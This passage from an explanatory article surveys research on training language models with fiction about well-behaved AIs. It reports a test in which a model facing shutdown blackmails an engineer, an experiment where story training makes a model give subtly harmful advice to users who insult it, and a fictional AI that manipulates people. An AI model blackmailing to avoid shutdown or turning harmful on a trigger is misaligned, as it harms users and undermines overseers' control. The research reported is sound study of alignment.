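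Anthropic has tried the method on models that people use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments mainly on the company's small and medium-sized models. One test put a model in a fictional company that planned to shut it down, and gave it the chance to blackmail an engineer. Training on stories about good AIs, together with documents about the principles Anthropic sets for its models, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Few of the stories resembled the test, and many showed an AI handling an ordinary difficult conversation while a narrator explained the AI's thoughts and feelings.

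This is better evidence than multiple-choice answers, because the model had to act. It also makes OpenAI's failure to find a clear benefit on realistic tasks harder to interpret. OpenAI used the documents from Tice and colleagues, so Anthropic's stories may have been better, but the two companies also used different models and tests. Anthropic had a more efficient method than stories. Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma cut the average rate of bad behaviour on three such tests from 22% to about 1%.

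### A good character in any society

Kutasov and colleagues weren't sure which features of the stories mattered, but *Story Imprinting* (2026) provides a clue. It trained GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 very short stories with only human characters. In 100 of the stories, someone insults a helpful character, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with insults.

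Models also learned more from characters who resembled them. In one experiment, helpful characters often talked about bees and dismissive ones about crows, and the assistant mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. If this also holds for fictional AIs, an assistant might learn very little from an honest starship mind that rarely speaks to anyone. CelestAI could be a worse influence than an obvious villain, because she is friendly, attentive and eager to help while she manipulates people into uploading.

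A story used for this purpose therefore needs a good AI character, but not a good society. A story about an honest AI in a corrupt and miserable city could be useful training text. "Letter from Utopia" would probably be of little use because it has hardly any AI in it, and a detailed account of how a future country shares its wealth might not make a model any more honest.

Literary quality may not matter much either. In *Machining Friction*, rhorst points out that stories for this purpose need a beneficial pattern of behaviour but can be very dull. Hyperstition has nevertheless tried to make AI fiction more readable. In 2026 it held a contest for stories written by AI, with Gwern Branwen among the judges. A critic's first impression, reported in The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, was that the results were not slop but not especially good. Gwern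 thought the best entries could be worth rereading after careful editing.

The entries ranged from urban horror to martial-arts comedy, and more of them were allegories about AI than the judges had expected. That could matter if anyone trains a model on them, because a fairy tale might carry a message about AIs that nobody chose. The contest only tested whether AI can write good fiction, so it doesn't show whether training on the fiction improves an AI.

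Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* estimates that only the equivalent of one to ten people work in this field full time. But generating the text costs little, so almost anyone can contribute. In *Make the future non-human beings deserve*, CaML and Sentient Futures offer $5,000 in prizes for texts that would teach AIs to care about animals and other sentient beings. Such texts fill a gap, because most of the worlds in FLI's contest gave animals little attention. A meat company could generate its own texts just as cheaply, and AI developers would have to decide whose to use.
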